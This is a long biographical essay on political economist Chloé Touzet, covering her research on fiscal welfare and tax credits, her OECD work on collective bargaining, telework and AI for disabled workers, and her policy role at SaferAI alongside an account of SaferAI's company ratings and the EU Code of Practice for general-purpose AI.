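# Chloé Touzet's career: from social policy research to AI policy at SaferAI

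## Education and research on welfare through the tax system

Chloé Touzet is a political economist who moved from social policy research to work on the governance of artificial intelligence (AI). She took master's degrees at Sciences Po, the Paris university of social sciences, and at the London School of Economics (LSE). She began a doctorate at Oxford in 2015 and completed it with a thesis dated 2019. She also spent five years as a policy researcher at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a Paris-based body that does policy research for its mostly rich member countries. She then joined SaferAI, a Paris-based non-profit that works on AI risk management. Her biography on the website of RUSI, a British security think tank, gives her title at SaferAI as head of policy, while her speaker page for the 2026 European Forum Alpbach, an Austrian conference, lists her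 as policy lead.

Touzet has two master's degrees, one in European affairs from Sciences Po and one in European political economy from the LSE, according to *Chloé Touzet*, her profile on the OECD's AI policy site. Grand Union DTP's *Chloe Touzet*, a page she wrote as a doctoral student for her training partnership, adds that she studied political science and European law at Sciences Po and wrote her LSE thesis on how European integration had affected national healthcare systems. Neither page dates the degrees. Like her later work on the tax code, the thesis looked at how a force from outside social policy proper changes what the welfare state does.

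At Oxford she joined the Department of Social Policy and Intervention and the Institute for New Economic Thinking. Her doctorate, supervised by Brian Nolan and Bernhard Ebbinghaus, was funded by the Economic and Social Research Council, Britain's public funder of social science, and a Clarendon scholarship from the university. She says she studied why policymakers use the tax system to pursue social and employment policy, and how this affects citizens' support for social policies and their consent to taxation.

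### Welfare that looks like a tax cut

Fiscal welfare is social policy carried out through the tax system instead of through benefits or public services. The idea goes back to the British scholar Richard Titmuss, who in 1958 distinguished social, occupational and fiscal welfare, which are roughly what the state provides, what employers provide, and what the state forgoes in tax. Zemmour and Morel recall in *Fiscal Welfare And Welfare State Reform In Europe* that Titmuss complained that scholars looked only at social welfare, although the other two were growing and often redistributed in the opposite direction.

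Suppose a government wants to give a low-paid worker 1,000 euros a year. If it uses a benefit, she makes a claim, a welfare office sends her the money, and the budget shows 1,000 euros of social spending. If it uses a tax credit, which is a sum subtracted from a person's tax bill, and she owes 1,500 euros of income tax, her bill drops to 500. She gains and the treasury loses the same amount either way. But with the tax credit, the budget shows 1,000 euros less revenue and no new spending, and she sees a smaller tax bill rather than help from the state.

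If she owes only 400 euros, an ordinary credit would cancel her bill and she would lose the other 600. Under some schemes, the tax office pays her the difference in cash, which makes the credit much like a benefit. The two credits Touzet later studied, one British and one French, both pay out this way.

A tax credit is one kind of social tax expenditure, meaning a tax reduction or exemption that serves a social purpose and reduces the state's revenue. "Tax" here includes the social security contributions that employers and workers pay on wages, which matters a great deal in France.

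### The inventory of French schemes

Touzet worked on these instruments with Nathalie Morel and Michaël Zemmour at LIEPP, Sciences Po's laboratory for the evaluation of public policy. The collaboration had begun by July 2015 and ran alongside her doctorate. In the working paper *Fiscal welfare in Europe*, Morel, Touzet and Zemmour (2016) argued that two decades of research on welfare reform had examined the roles of politics, institutions and ideas but overlooked tax instruments. American researchers were the exception. In 1997, the political scientist Christopher Howard had written of a "hidden welfare state" in the United States.

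Morel, Touzet and Zemmour (2015) went further than Howard. In *The Transformative Power of Fiscal Welfare in Europe*, they suggested that tax breaks had also been the hidden part of welfare *reform* in Europe since the 1990s. A government that could never openly privatise a social service might instead offer a tax credit to people who bought the service privately, and let a private industry grow up around the credit. It could favour the voters it cared about, with less public scrutiny and fewer actors able to block the change.

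To examine this hypothesis in one country, they compiled what they describe as an exhaustive database of French social tax expenditures for 2014. According to *A Bismarckian Type of Fiscal Welfare?*, a working paper that draws on the database, most of the schemes are in employment, family and health policy, and most concern social security contributions. "Bismarckian" refers to welfare states, such as Germany's and France's, that are based on social insurance funded by workers' and employers' contributions on wages. When contributions provide so much of the funding, relief from them is the obvious form of tax break. Lower taxation of couples and families is an older practice, and has been a core part of French social policy since the Second World War.

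In *From the hidden welfare state to the hidden part of welfare state reform*, Zemmour, Morel and Touzet found that governments used tax breaks in employment policy to get around features of the system that they could not easily change. France has a high minimum wage, and employers pay high contributions on top of it, so low-paid workers cost them a lot. Cutting the minimum wage would cause open conflict, whereas exempting employers from part of the contributions lowers the cost of the job without changing the worker's pay.

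In health care and pensions, by contrast, Zemmour and colleagues argue that tax breaks moved resources out of the social security funds and into collective private insurance. When an employer raises wages, the increase is subject to contributions that finance the public funds. If the employer instead puts the money into a company insurance plan that is exempt from some of those contributions, the private insurer gains a premium and the public funds lose a little income, even though nobody has voted to shrink social security.

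*Tax cuts or social investment?*, a study from the same laboratory, is the better guide to the sums involved, though Touzet had no part in it. It puts French tax expenditures for employment and social policy at more than 1.3% of GDP in 2011. At least €6 billion went to measures that cost over €62,500 a year for each job created, and half a billion to measures that cost over €160,000. Some of the schemes were therefore poor value as a way to create jobs, which makes it more interesting that governments kept using them.

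*Fiscal welfare in Europe* (2018), which the three published in the *Journal of European Social Policy*, offers several reasons why governments chose tax breaks. When budgets are tight and finance ministries watch spending closely, a tax break is easier to pass than a new benefit. Parties that disagree about welfare can agree on a tax break, because the left can see it as help for a group in need and the right can see it as a tax cut. Tax breaks also let governments privatise social insurance discreetly. Finally, governments can use them as incentives, redistributing money to people because they take a job, hire a cleaner or buy insurance rather than because they are poor or ill.

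The article rightly presents these as hypotheses. An inventory for a single year can show where the tax breaks are and which institutions they work around, but not what ministers intended or whether the balance was shifting over time. Comparing countries is even harder because the data are patchy, as the article stresses. The claim about weak scrutiny does have independent support. The Council on Economic Policies' *Shedding Light on the Use of Tax Expenditures for Social Spending* reports that more than half of countries have never published a report on their tax expenditures, whereas direct social spending generally comes up for debate with every annual budget.

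### Why the left chose tax credits

Touzet's doctoral thesis, *The politics of negative expansion* (2019), asks why left-wing governments in Britain and France turned to tax credits, instead of benefits, to support low-income groups in the 2000s. Both governments departed from their country's traditions of income support. Little research existed on this choice of instrument. In *Fiscal or Social?*, Clegg (2015) likewise noted that, outside the American literature, hardly anyone had asked why governments picked one instrument over another to "make work pay", which means topping up low earnings so that a job leaves people better off than unemployment.

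The British case began when the Labour government replaced Family Credit, a benefit, with the Working Families' Tax Credit, for parents who worked at least 16 hours a week. The *Tax Credits Act 1999 Explanatory Notes* (1999) estimated that it would reach about one and a half million families at a cost of around £4.9 billion, or about £3,300 per family. The tax authority took over the payments, and after the first six months employers were to pay the credit with wages where appropriate. A family lost 55 pence of credit for every pound of net earnings above £90 a week.

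France's *prime pour l'emploi* (employment bonus) was much smaller. Lionel Jospin's government set out the formula in the bill it put before the Assemblée nationale, *Projet de loi portant création d'une prime pour l'emploi* (2001). For most workers, the credit was 2.2 per cent of earnings up to the full-time minimum wage, which was then 68,583 francs a year. Above that it shrank, reaching zero at 1.4 times the minimum wage. A single person working full time on the minimum wage would have received about 1,500 francs (230 euros) for the year. The tax office would deduct the credit from income tax and pay out any excess.

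The French Parliament first voted to exempt low wages from two social levies, but the Constitutional Council, which reviews French laws, rejected the exemption. *La prime pour l'emploi, un instrument ambigu* (2001), an analysis from the weeks after the government announced its new tax credit, recounts this and notes that ministers had also passed over a negative income tax. The ruling explains why France ended up with a credit instead of an exemption, but not why the government wanted to use the tax and contribution system, since the exemption would have used it too. It also doesn't explain Britain's policy, which no court ruling had forced.

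The joint papers suggest that budget politics drew the left to tax credits in both countries, because a left-wing government could spend more on the working poor and show the result as lower taxes. This explanation fits the title of the thesis if "negative expansion" means expanding welfare by collecting less, but it is a hypothesis from the joint work, not a finding of the thesis. The idea that tax instruments escape scrutiny fits exemptions for company insurance plans better than these two cases, and it does not explain the left's choice of tax credits, which were introduced openly. The French bill went to a joint committee of the two houses, then back to the Assemblée for a new reading and a final one. In Britain, the Chancellor announced the first credit in a Budget speech, and more than 170 organisations and individuals answered the consultation on its successors.

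### Do tax credits build support for welfare?

Even if Parliament notices a tax credit, the people who receive it may not think of it as welfare. The second half of Touzet's doctoral project is about policy feedback, the effect of an existing policy on what citizens later think, want and vote for. People who receive a traditional benefit, such as a pension or an allowance, tend to defend it because they know where it comes from and want to keep it. In *(Un)Knitting the Social Fabric*, a paper for a conference in Chicago in March 2018, Touzet (2018) asked whether people who receive a tax credit defend it too.

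She used two national opinion surveys, British Social Attitudes and the Barometer run by DREES (the statistics department of the French social ministries), to look for breaks in the answers around the time each country introduced its tax credit. She tested whether tax credits win support among recipients, whether recipients support welfare spending in general, and whether the switch from benefits to tax credits alters the willingness of recipients and net contributors to pay taxes. Her preliminary result was that tax credits do not produce the positive feedback that researchers associate with benefits. This led her to worry that, in the long run, the switch could transform the welfare state as public support for it wanes.

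Touzet dates the French prime pour l'emploi correctly. The Assemblée nationale adopted the final text on 15 May 2001, and it became law on 30 May (Lafore and Willmann, 2001, *Prime pour l'emploi*). But she wrongly dates the introduction of the British "Working Tax Credit" to 1998. That year the Chancellor only announced an earlier scheme, the *Working Families'* Tax Credit, and payments began on 5 October 1999. Parliament created the Working Tax Credit in 2002 (Inland Revenue, 2002, *Tax Credits Act 2002*), and it started in April 2003.

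This slip would be minor in most papers, but it could matter in a study that looks for a break when the credit was introduced, because a break placed in 1998 would capture the response to a speech, before any family had received the new credit.

Even with the dates corrected, the design has trouble isolating the effect of the instrument. In Britain, the amount and the conditions changed along with the instrument. The new credit included a childcare element worth 70 per cent of eligible costs, while Family Credit had offered only a more limited allowance for them. Britain also introduced a national minimum wage in the same year. Any of these changes could explain a shift in attitudes, or the lack of one. France offers a cleaner date, but the *prime pour l'emploi* did not replace a benefit, so it can show the effect of adding a tax credit but not of replacing a benefit with one.

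The small size of the French credit also makes the result hard to interpret. If receiving 230 euros a year did not make workers strong supporters of the welfare state, the reason may be that the money came through the tax office, or that the amount was so small. Many workers may not have known about the credit at all. In 2001 the government printed five million leaflets and sent personal letters to people who seemed likely to qualify, according to a ministerial answer published by the Assemblée nationale. That is some evidence for Touzet's suspicion that people see tax credits differently from benefits, but it also suggests a simpler explanation for the result, that people cannot reward a policy they have not heard of.

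The surveys could show whether opinion changed when the credits were introduced, and Touzet's preliminary finding was that it did not change in the way research on benefits would predict. This does not by itself show that support for the welfare state declined, because a policy can fail to increase support without reducing it. To show a decline, she would have had to track opinion for years after the change, in countries where many other things were also affecting it.

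## Labour policy research at the OECD

Touzet joined the OECD around the time she finished her thesis. The OECD's *Employment Outlook 2019* lists her, with Sandrine Cazes and Andrea Garnero, as a contributor to its fifth chapter. It came out on 25 April 2019, according to *OECD's Employment Outlook calls for a "Transition Agenda that Works for All"*, a notice from TUAC, the trade unions' advisory committee to the OECD, so she must have been working there by early that year. Her report on AI and disability was published on 24 November 2023. According to her RUSI biography, she spent five years at the OECD, so she probably arrived in late 2018 or early 2019 and left around the turn of 2024.

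She worked in the Directorate for Employment, Labour and Social Affairs, which compares labour markets and social policies across the member countries. Its analysts write mainly for governments, unions and employers' associations. They publish some of this work as working papers under their own names, but much of it goes into joint volumes such as the *Employment Outlook*, the OECD's annual report on labour markets.

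Touzet was one of four analysts who drafted *Negotiating Our Way Up* (Cazes, Garnero et al., 2019), the OECD's book on collective bargaining, with money from the German labour ministry. Labour ministries, unions and employers' associations filled in questionnaires about bargaining in their own countries, and the drafters discussed the work with government delegates and the bodies that represent business and labour at the OECD. An academic could hardly gather such information alone, but the people who supply it have an interest in how their national system is portrayed.

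Her 2023 OECD speaker profile lists her subjects as job quality, collective bargaining, working time, telework and the role of AI in the future of work. She published on them in roughly that order, with work on both job quality and collective bargaining appearing in 2019.

### Collective bargaining and job quality

*Negotiating Our Way Up* is about collective bargaining, the negotiation of pay and working conditions between employers and workers' organisations. Touzet is credited as an author on three of its chapters: the overview, a chapter on job quality and a closing chapter on the future of work. In the *Overview*, Cazes, Garnero and Touzet first report that the share of workers in OECD countries who belong to a union fell from 33% on average in 1975 to 16% in 2018, and that the share covered by a collective agreement fell from 45% in 1985 to 32% in 2017. Factory closures and changes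 in the make-up of the workforce explain only a small part of the fall in membership, though people often blame them for it.

For the chapter on job quality, *A Hard Day's Night*, Cazes, Garnero and colleagues looked beyond pay to aspects of work such as safety, hours, training and harassment. They compared the ways workers can raise problems with management. Some firms hold regular meetings between managers and staff, some have union delegates or other representatives, and some have both. Across European countries, workers whose firms held regular meetings, with or without representatives, had better working environments than workers with neither. Workers who had representatives but no meetings were under more strain than workers with neither.

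Cazes and colleagues do not claim that representatives make work worse or that regular meetings with managers make it better. They note that where conditions are bad and managers refuse to talk, strained workers may seek out representatives, who have legal protection against dismissal. They also note that managers who hold regular meetings may be the kind who would look after their staff anyway.

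The unions drew stronger conclusions from the book. In *Collective bargaining put under the OECD's magnifying glass*, TUAC welcomed it as part of a change at the OECD, whose reports had not always been favourable to unions. TUAC also interpreted the book as showing that good relations between unions and employers raise productivity, because working environments are better on average in countries where both sides are well organised. The average is higher in those countries, but Cazes and colleagues found no statistically significant link between a country's bargaining system and the quality of its working environments.

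### Bargaining by the self-employed

In January 2020, Touzet and four OECD colleagues, including Bassanini and Broecke, addressed one problem from this work in *Collective Bargaining in Times of Platform Work*, an article in a journal for competition lawyers. They asked whether people who drive or deliver for apps, most of whom count as self-employed, should be able to negotiate their pay together.

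Competition law is an obstacle to collective bargaining by self-employed workers because it forbids cartels, in which independent businesses agree not to compete. If all the plumbers in a town agree on a price, for example, their customers pay more. The law usually treats a self-employed courier as a business too, so couriers who agree on a minimum price per delivery are fixing prices, whereas employees who do the same work may bargain through a union. The European Court of Justice ruled in 2014 that the cartel rules do not apply to the "false self-employed", who are employees in all but name, but do apply to other self-employed people. Uber also used the price-fixing argument to challenge a Seattle ordinance that let drivers unionise.

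Bassanini and colleagues see a case for an exception where the buyer of the work is much stronger than the seller. They rely on monopsony, in which workers have so few alternatives that an employer can hold down both pay and employment. Suppose a delivery firm has ten couriers at €10 an hour and would have to offer €11 to attract an eleventh. If it must pay everyone the same, hiring her costs €21 an hour, €11 for her and €1 more for each of the other ten. If she would bring in only €15, the firm does not hire her. But if the couriers negotiate a flat rate of €12, the eleventh costs only €12 and the firm hires her, so bargaining raises both pay and employment. A rate above €15 would lead to job losses instead.

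Evidence is needed to establish how far this applies to real couriers and drivers. The article describes workers on the border of self-employment as even more exposed to monopsony than ordinary employees, but the one study it cites for this is about Uber drivers, which is thin support for a claim about a whole class of workers. Such limited evidence does suit the article's cautious proposal to weigh costs and benefits before granting an exemption and to start with groups that have few other options.

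The first remedy is to enforce existing labour law. Some employers call people self-employed only to avoid taxes, regulation and unions, and reclassifying them as employees would give them the right to bargain. But enforcement does little for a driver who is hard to classify. Like an employee, she cannot set her own rates or send a substitute, but she chooses her hours, uses her own car and may also drive for a rival app. In such cases, courts typically decide that she is not an employee and must therefore be self-employed.

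Like the governments in Touzet's thesis, a government that wants to help this driver can choose among several instruments, one of which is labour law. Canada has recognised "dependent contractors" since the mid-1960s and lets them bargain alongside permanent employees. If the category is too narrow, it leaves out most such workers. A looser one, like the British category of "worker", covers more people but leaves more for the courts to decide, and employers may use it to downgrade existing employees. California's AB5 law reversed the presumption, so that a worker counts as an employee unless someone can prove that she is self-employed.

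The government can also change competition law or enforce it less strictly. In France, Italy and Spain, the authorities have not intervened when unions of platform workers negotiate, but they could start to without a new law. Ireland added an exemption to its Competition Act in 2017. It covered voice-over actors, session musicians and freelance journalists, and allowed unions to apply on behalf of other workers who are falsely self-employed or fully dependent on one or two clients. A union that applies must show that bargaining would have "no or minimal economic effect" on the market. Since a substantial pay rise has an economic effect, this condition comes close to defeating the purpose of the exemption.

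Some academics and unions would let all self-employed workers bargain unless the authorities could show why a particular group should not. Bassanini and colleagues are wary of this because it conflicts with most existing competition rules and would require the authorities to check a great many agreements after they were made. The strongest and best organised groups might also use it more than the workers it was meant for.

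### Working time and telework

Touzet next studied working hours. The *OECD Employment Outlook 2021* credits Cazes, Touzet and Martin with its chapter on working time regulation, and the 2022 edition names her as one of four lead authors for a chapter on how working time policies affect well-being and the economy.

For the 2021 chapter, *Working time and its regulation in OECD countries*, the OECD sent labour ministries, unions and employers' organisations questionnaires that its staff had already filled in as far as they could. The rules differed a great deal, but the differences often had little effect on a typical week. In many countries that let employers exceed the normal limit on weekly hours, this flexibility made no significant difference to the median full-time employee's hours.

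Rules on telework seemed to matter more. Before the pandemic, telework was more common in countries where employees had an enforceable right to request it, and most common where collective agreements granted that right. This fits the OECD's case for bargaining, but the cause may run the other way, since unions may find it easier to win a right to telework where many people already do it.

In February 2023, Touzet reviewed the data and research on how telework affects men and women in *Teleworking through the gender looking glass*. She argued that researchers first needed to agree on what counts as telework. In *Teleworking through a gender lens*, a chapter based on the paper, she defines it as work away from one's usual workplace, in normal hours, using information and communications technology. Most surveys instead ask about work from home, and some would count someone who finishes a report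 at home after dinner, although this is overtime rather than telework.

The choice of definition can reverse the gender gap in telework. In 2015, an average of 10.4% of men and 7.7% of women teleworked regularly across 28 OECD countries. Yet in the European Union in 2019, 11.8% of women and 10.7% of men worked from home at least occasionally. A government that saw only the EU figures might think that women had slightly better access to telework than men.

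Before the pandemic, women teleworked less than men even though they were more likely to have jobs that could be done remotely. Touzet doubts that they were less keen to telework, because in surveys from 2020 more women than men wanted to work from home often. Discrimination in access to telework and women's greater use of other flexible arrangements remain possible reasons.

Touzet found that research on the effects of telework was divided. In some studies, women benefit from commuting less. In others, men spend the time saved on leisure while women spend it on housework. In an Italian study, one of the few with causal evidence, workers who could choose their place and hours of work had a better work-life balance, and both men and women did more housework and care. Touzet concluded that telework tends to mirror existing inequalities in a couple or a firm.

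The findings on pay are less favourable to women. Telework is sometimes associated with higher wages, but men receive this premium more consistently than women. There is little research on careers, and its findings are mixed. Telework may allow a mother to keep her full hours after childbirth, but she may also miss out on a promotion if her manager judges people by how often they are in the office.

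Most of these studies use data from before the pandemic, when teleworkers were more often highly educated and well paid, so their results may not apply to the much larger group who telework now. Many also show only correlations. Because the available data did not link men's and women's use of telework to their pay and careers, Touzet called for regular surveys that would do this and record how many days people telework.

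### AI and people with disabilities

Touzet's largest AI project at the OECD, which she led, was on access to jobs. In *Using AI to support people with disability in the labour market* (2023), she drew on interviews with more than 70 stakeholders to examine what AI could do for disabled workers, the obstacles to using it and how governments could help. She also collected 142 examples of AI-powered tools.

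About one in seven working-age adults in OECD countries identifies as having a disability, according to the OECD's *Disability, Work and Inclusion*. Accounts of Touzet's study differ on how much harder it is for them to find work. AAATE's *OECD research on AI for labour market accessibility* (2023), a European assistive technology association's account of a talk she gave, puts their risk of unemployment at three times that of others. *AI For Assistive Technology And Labour*, a summary by a contributor to the study, puts it at 2.3 times. The second figure is better to use because it is for OECD countries in 2019, while the first has no stated year or place. The contributor also reports that the employment rate of disabled people was 27 percentage points lower. That gap reflects people who have given up looking for work, whom unemployment figures leave out.

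Touzet sorted the tools into four groups. By the contributor's count, 60% help with the disability directly, for example by producing live captions for deaf people or recognising speech that most software cannot. Another 25% adapt the surroundings, for example by simplifying a text or making a job-matching site accessible. About 8% help others improve access, for example by recommending workplace adjustments, and 5% create new kinds of work, such as operating logistics vehicles remotely. AAATE puts the first group at under half. According to AAATE, the discussion at the talk fed into the report, so Touzet may have revised the classification before publication.

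The sources agree that more than three-quarters of the tools could not exist without AI, and AAATE gives the figure as 77%, or about 109 of the 142. Touzet set out to collect AI-powered tools, so the figure does not describe assistive technology as a whole. AI was also not necessarily the first way to meet each need. Human captioners transcribed speech for deaf people long before software could, and AI mainly changes the cost and convenience. Of the tools collected, 45% were still in development.

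Universities and small firms produced almost half of the tools, which helps explain the obstacles. Such developers may find money for a prototype but not for the next stage, and they struggle to get data and computing power. Few AI specialists know much about accessibility. Once a tool is ready, its makers face slow reimbursement procedures and employers who know little about accessibility, and the people it could help may never hear of it.

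Yet the barrier to adoption that interviewees mentioned most was that developers did not involve users enough. This leads to tools that solve the wrong problem or are impractical at work. New tools may also be incompatible with the devices people already have. More funding alone would not solve this, and might pay for more prototypes that nobody can use.

The same neglect of users creates risks. A system trained on data that leave out people with disabilities will make more errors with them, and those errors can do more harm. When live captions fail, a deaf person may be unable to follow the meeting, while a hearing person loses only a convenience. A biased hiring system could screen out disabled applicants before anyone has met them.

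Privacy concerns make bias harder to fix. Touzet recommended that governments support the collection of better data on accessibility, which should make AI systems more accurate for disabled people. But people with rare conditions are easy to identify, even in data without names, and more detailed data about unusual voices or ways of moving make them easier to recognise.

Touzet found that some governments had begun to act but had not done nearly enough. Her proposals include explicit rules against discriminatory uses of AI, changes to liability law and better quality control. To help developers, governments could provide venture capital and simplify reimbursement, and universities could teach accessibility to computer science students. She also wanted accessibility requirements in public procurement, because these cover both the ordinary office software and the specialist tools that disabled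 workers need.

The European Disability Forum's *OECD report on Artificial Intelligence and Employment of People with Disabilities* makes clear that many of these ideas came from the people she interviewed. They know the field well, but the developers among them also have an interest in public money for development. Interviews are good for finding obstacles, but they cannot show how common each one is, because the answers depend on who takes part. A collection of tools also cannot show whether any of them helped someone find or keep a job. The experts warned that AI alone would not change the attitudes that lead employers to turn disabled people away.

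The study describes AI as it was in 2023, when generative chatbots were still new to most workplaces. In a later OECD study of accessibility in education, interviewees welcomed free chatbots, but some said that learners and teachers struggled to keep up with new tools. The OECD again found that new companies had trouble reaching users. The OECD's *Recent policy developments on AI in the labour market* (2026) reports that governments still handle most AI issues at work through existing labour policies, with few rules written specifically for AI.

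## The move to SaferAI and the work of its policy head

Touzet moved to SaferAI between late 2023, when she was presenting her OECD report on AI and disability, and February 2025, when she was already writing for SaferAI. An undated job advertisement, SaferAI's *Head of Policy*, helps narrow this down. It invited applications until 10 July from people who could, among other things, prepare a strategy for the coming French AI summit. The year must be 2024, because the advertisement mentions an American AI safety consortium that dates from early 2024, and France held the summit in February 2025.

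The wording of the advertisement suggests that this was the job Touzet took. The role was to ensure that policymakers "in France, in Europe and internationally" push for adequate risk management, and her profile on the OECD's AI policy site describes her duties in almost the same words. If she was hired through this advertisement, she started in the second half of 2024 or very early in 2025. That would leave a gap of some months after the OECD, unless the "five years" in her biographies is rounded.

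Touzet does not seem to have publicly explained why she changed field, and none of her biographies gives a reason. SaferAI's advertisement required policy experience, fluent French and English, and skill in dealing with policymakers, while knowledge of AI governance was only a "nice to have". Touzet had spent years working with labour ministries and fitted that description well, which may be why SaferAI wanted her even without a record in AI safety.

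### SaferAI and its ratings

Siméon Campos founded SaferAI in 2023. He had earlier co-founded EffiSciences, which ran courses in responsible AI, according to *Siméon Campos*, his profile on the OECD site. SaferAI wants AI developers to manage risk as older hazardous industries do. In *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk to AI safety researchers, Campos (2025) pointed out that the chemical, aviation and nuclear industries deal with very different dangers but have arrived at much the same steps for managing them.

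SaferAI rates companies on how far they follow such steps. It published its first ratings in October 2024 and a second round in July 2025. For the second round, it used 65 criteria to score the companies' safety frameworks, the documents that set out how they will handle dangerous capabilities. One criterion was whether outsiders test a company's models. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) explains that a company got 0% on a criterion if its framework did not mention the matter and 100% if it had put exemplary measures in place.

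Anthropic came first with 35%, ahead of OpenAI with 33%, Meta with 22%, Google DeepMind with 20% and xAI with 18%, TIME reported. A company that adopted the best practices found anywhere in the industry would still have scored only 53% on SaferAI's scale, according to the ratings site, as quoted in beSpacific's *Are AI companies committed to a safe future?*

Google DeepMind objected that the ratings left out much of its safety work. Campos accepted that Google did some good safety research, but said that its policies contained few solid commitments and that it had released Gemini 2.5 without safety information. Both may be right, because a company can work carefully while promising little. The ratings mostly measure the promises, which outsiders can at least hold a company to.

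Changes between the two rounds are harder to interpret because SaferAI made its method more detailed in between. Meta's score rose from 14% and xAI's from 0%, while those of Anthropic and Google DeepMind fell. Anthropic's score fell partly because, days before releasing its Claude 4 models, the company dropped a commitment to protect models of that level against theft by insiders.

### Advice, standards and leadership

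SaferAI also advises governments and companies. A French parliamentary office for science and technology invited it to a hearing on the cybersecurity and national security risks of AI, and Campos says it co-wrote the risk management framework of G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi. Helping companies write these frameworks creates a potential conflict of interest, since SaferAI also grades them. Outsiders also cannot fully check who funds SaferAI. It told a grantmaker on Manifund, a website for charitable grants, that it had institutional and private funders from the AI safety field but could not publish a detailed list.

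SaferAI's work on technical standards draws less attention but may last longer. The EU's AI Act states many duties in general terms and relies on European standards bodies to turn them into rules companies can follow, as CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* explains. James Gealy, a former aviation engineer who leads this work, co-leads the project for a European standard on AI risk management. He also edits an international specification on benchmarking and red-teaming language models, according to AI Standards Hub's *James Gealy*. Red-teaming means trying to make a model misbehave to find its weaknesses.

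Campos still described himself as running SaferAI in August 2025. His OECD profile now lists him as founder and board member, and BlueDot Impact's announcement of a 2026 online event, *Inside SaferAI*, names Henry Papadatos as executive director. According to his own OECD profile, Papadatos was previously managing director and led the development of the ratings.

### Touzet's role

Touzet led policy engagement at SaferAI, according to the Manifund grant write-up, which dates from when Campos was still in charge. It credits other people with the ratings and the standards. The grantmaker, Adam Gleave, thought that SaferAI had quickly become a reputable source on AI risk management, but worried that its inexperienced leadership was taking on too many kinds of work. According to the write-up, many of the staff were junior, and most of the experienced ones came from neighbouring fields. One example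 it gives is policy experience in labour, which fits Touzet.

According to her RUSI biography, Touzet produces AI policy research and leads stakeholder engagement, which in practice means dealing with officials, companies and civil society groups. She is also responsible for outreach to policymakers on the development and deployment of general-purpose AI, according to her OECD profile. General-purpose AI is the AI Act's term for models that can perform many different tasks and be built into many products.

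SaferAI advertised for a head of policy who would get to know the French policy world better, build coalitions in Europe and across the Atlantic, organise workshops and make sure that the Paris summit dealt adequately with safety. The head of policy would work with Cornelia Kutterer, a senior adviser who had run Microsoft's EU government affairs. The advertisement sets out SaferAI's plans for the post and is not evidence of what Touzet went on to do.

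Touzet's work includes public speaking, and the European Forum Alpbach listed her as a speaker in 2025 and 2026. Her 2025 speaker page describes her five years at the OECD as research on "labor, AI and inequalities". AI was only one of her subjects there, so this description makes her change of field look smaller than it was.

Alpbach called her policy lead rather than head of policy in both years, but it describes much the same duties, so the different title does not indicate a promotion or demotion. The 2026 Alpbach page is the latest evidence that she held the post. Because the forum takes place in August, the page suggests that she was at SaferAI that summer but cannot confirm that she was still there at the end of the year.

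### The Code of Practice and SaferAI's part in it

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is the central text for anyone doing this job in Europe. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts legal duties on the makers of such models but leaves much of the detail open, and the Code fills it in. Companies can choose whether to sign the Code, but those that don't must find another way to show that they comply with the Act.

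The EU's AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees these models, published a first draft of the Code in November 2024. Nine experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, led the drafting of its safety and security chapter, and more than a thousand organisations and individuals commented on the Code. The final text appeared in July 2025. According to Partnership on AI's *Shaping the EU AI Act’s Code of Practice*, the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, approved it just before the Act's rules on general-purpose models took effect on 2 August.

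SaferAI first tried to influence who would write the Code. It hosted a workshop in Brussels for more than 50 people to build support for including civil society in the drafting. Its co-hosts were the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, and Kai Zenner, an adviser in the European Parliament. The workshop probably took place before Touzet arrived, because the advertisement for a head of policy already reports it.

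Papadatos later commented on the drafts, as he notes in *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025), an article for the website AI Frontiers. Some 1,400 others also commented, and he does not claim there that any passage came from SaferAI. Campos likewise says only that the Code improves on a risk management framework SaferAI had published earlier. Touzet was at SaferAI for at least the last months of the drafting and may well have taken part, but none of these accounts mentions a contribution by her.

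The Code has three chapters. Those on transparency and copyright are for all makers of general-purpose models. The chapter on safety and security is only for makers of models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic computer calculations). *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an encyclopedia article, gives the threshold for general-purpose models as 10²³, a hundredth of that amount.

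Campos says the higher threshold is roughly the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. He also describes a clause that reduces repeated work for companies. For example, a company that releases a model in three sizes has little extra to do for the smaller two if it shows that the largest is safe and applies similar protections to the others. By August 2025 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI had signed the safety chapter, while Meta had refused.

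### What the safety chapter asks of companies

Under the safety chapter, a company starts by writing a framework for assessing and reducing risk. It must define in advance, in measurable terms, which levels of capability would be unacceptable. It might decide, for instance, to stop if a model scores 70% on a certain test. If the company chose the limit only after seeing the result, with a release date approaching, it would be tempted to choose one that its model had not reached.

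The company then identifies the risks of the particular model. It must always consider four:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- cyberattacks
- loss of human control over the model
- harmful manipulation of people

It must also look for others, taking into account what the model can do, how it tends to behave and which tools it can use. Papadatos found in July 2025 that no company's framework dealt fully with all four. Anthropic's did not address manipulation, for example, and Meta's left out loss of control.

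The company then analyses each risk, using risk modelling to set out the steps that could lead to harm. In a cyberattack, for example, a criminal group might gain access to the model, use it to find a flaw in a hospital's software, write an attack and shut down the hospital's systems. Tests can then show whether the model can find such a flaw and write the attack.

Test results do not show how likely the harm is, because that also depends on how many criminals would try and how well hospitals defend themselves. The Code therefore calls for an estimate of both probability and severity, in words, numbers or broad ranges. In an example from Campos, a company might conclude that there is a 1 to 10% chance of someone misusing its model to kill more than a thousand people. He suspects that some companies already make such estimates but keep them private because they would look bad.

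If the estimated risk is above the accepted level, the company has to reduce it and repeat the assessment. Campos reads the Code as forbidding release while the risk remains unacceptable. In his view, this would rule out falling back on a temporary safeguard when long-term measures are not ready, which Anthropic's policy allowed at the time.

The company must also protect the model from theft. Campos takes this to mean that no criminal group or dishonest employee should be able to steal its weights, the numbers produced by training that make up the model. He doubted that companies would manage this by mid-2026, although he expected them to meet most of the other commitments by then.

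Independent evaluators must test the model alongside the company's staff, and the company sends the AI Office a report on each model. It must report serious incidents within two to fifteen days, depending on their severity. The public gets only summaries of the framework and the model reports, and Campos expects the summaries to omit the risk estimates.

The chapter leaves the most important choice, how much risk is acceptable, to the companies, so a company can follow every step of the Code and still accept a risk that most people would reject. Papadatos contrasts this with American aviation, where the regulator allows less than one catastrophic accident per billion flight hours, or one in about 114,000 years of continuous flight by a single aircraft. He would like regulators to set such limits for AI eventually, but concedes that this is still hard to do for every risk.

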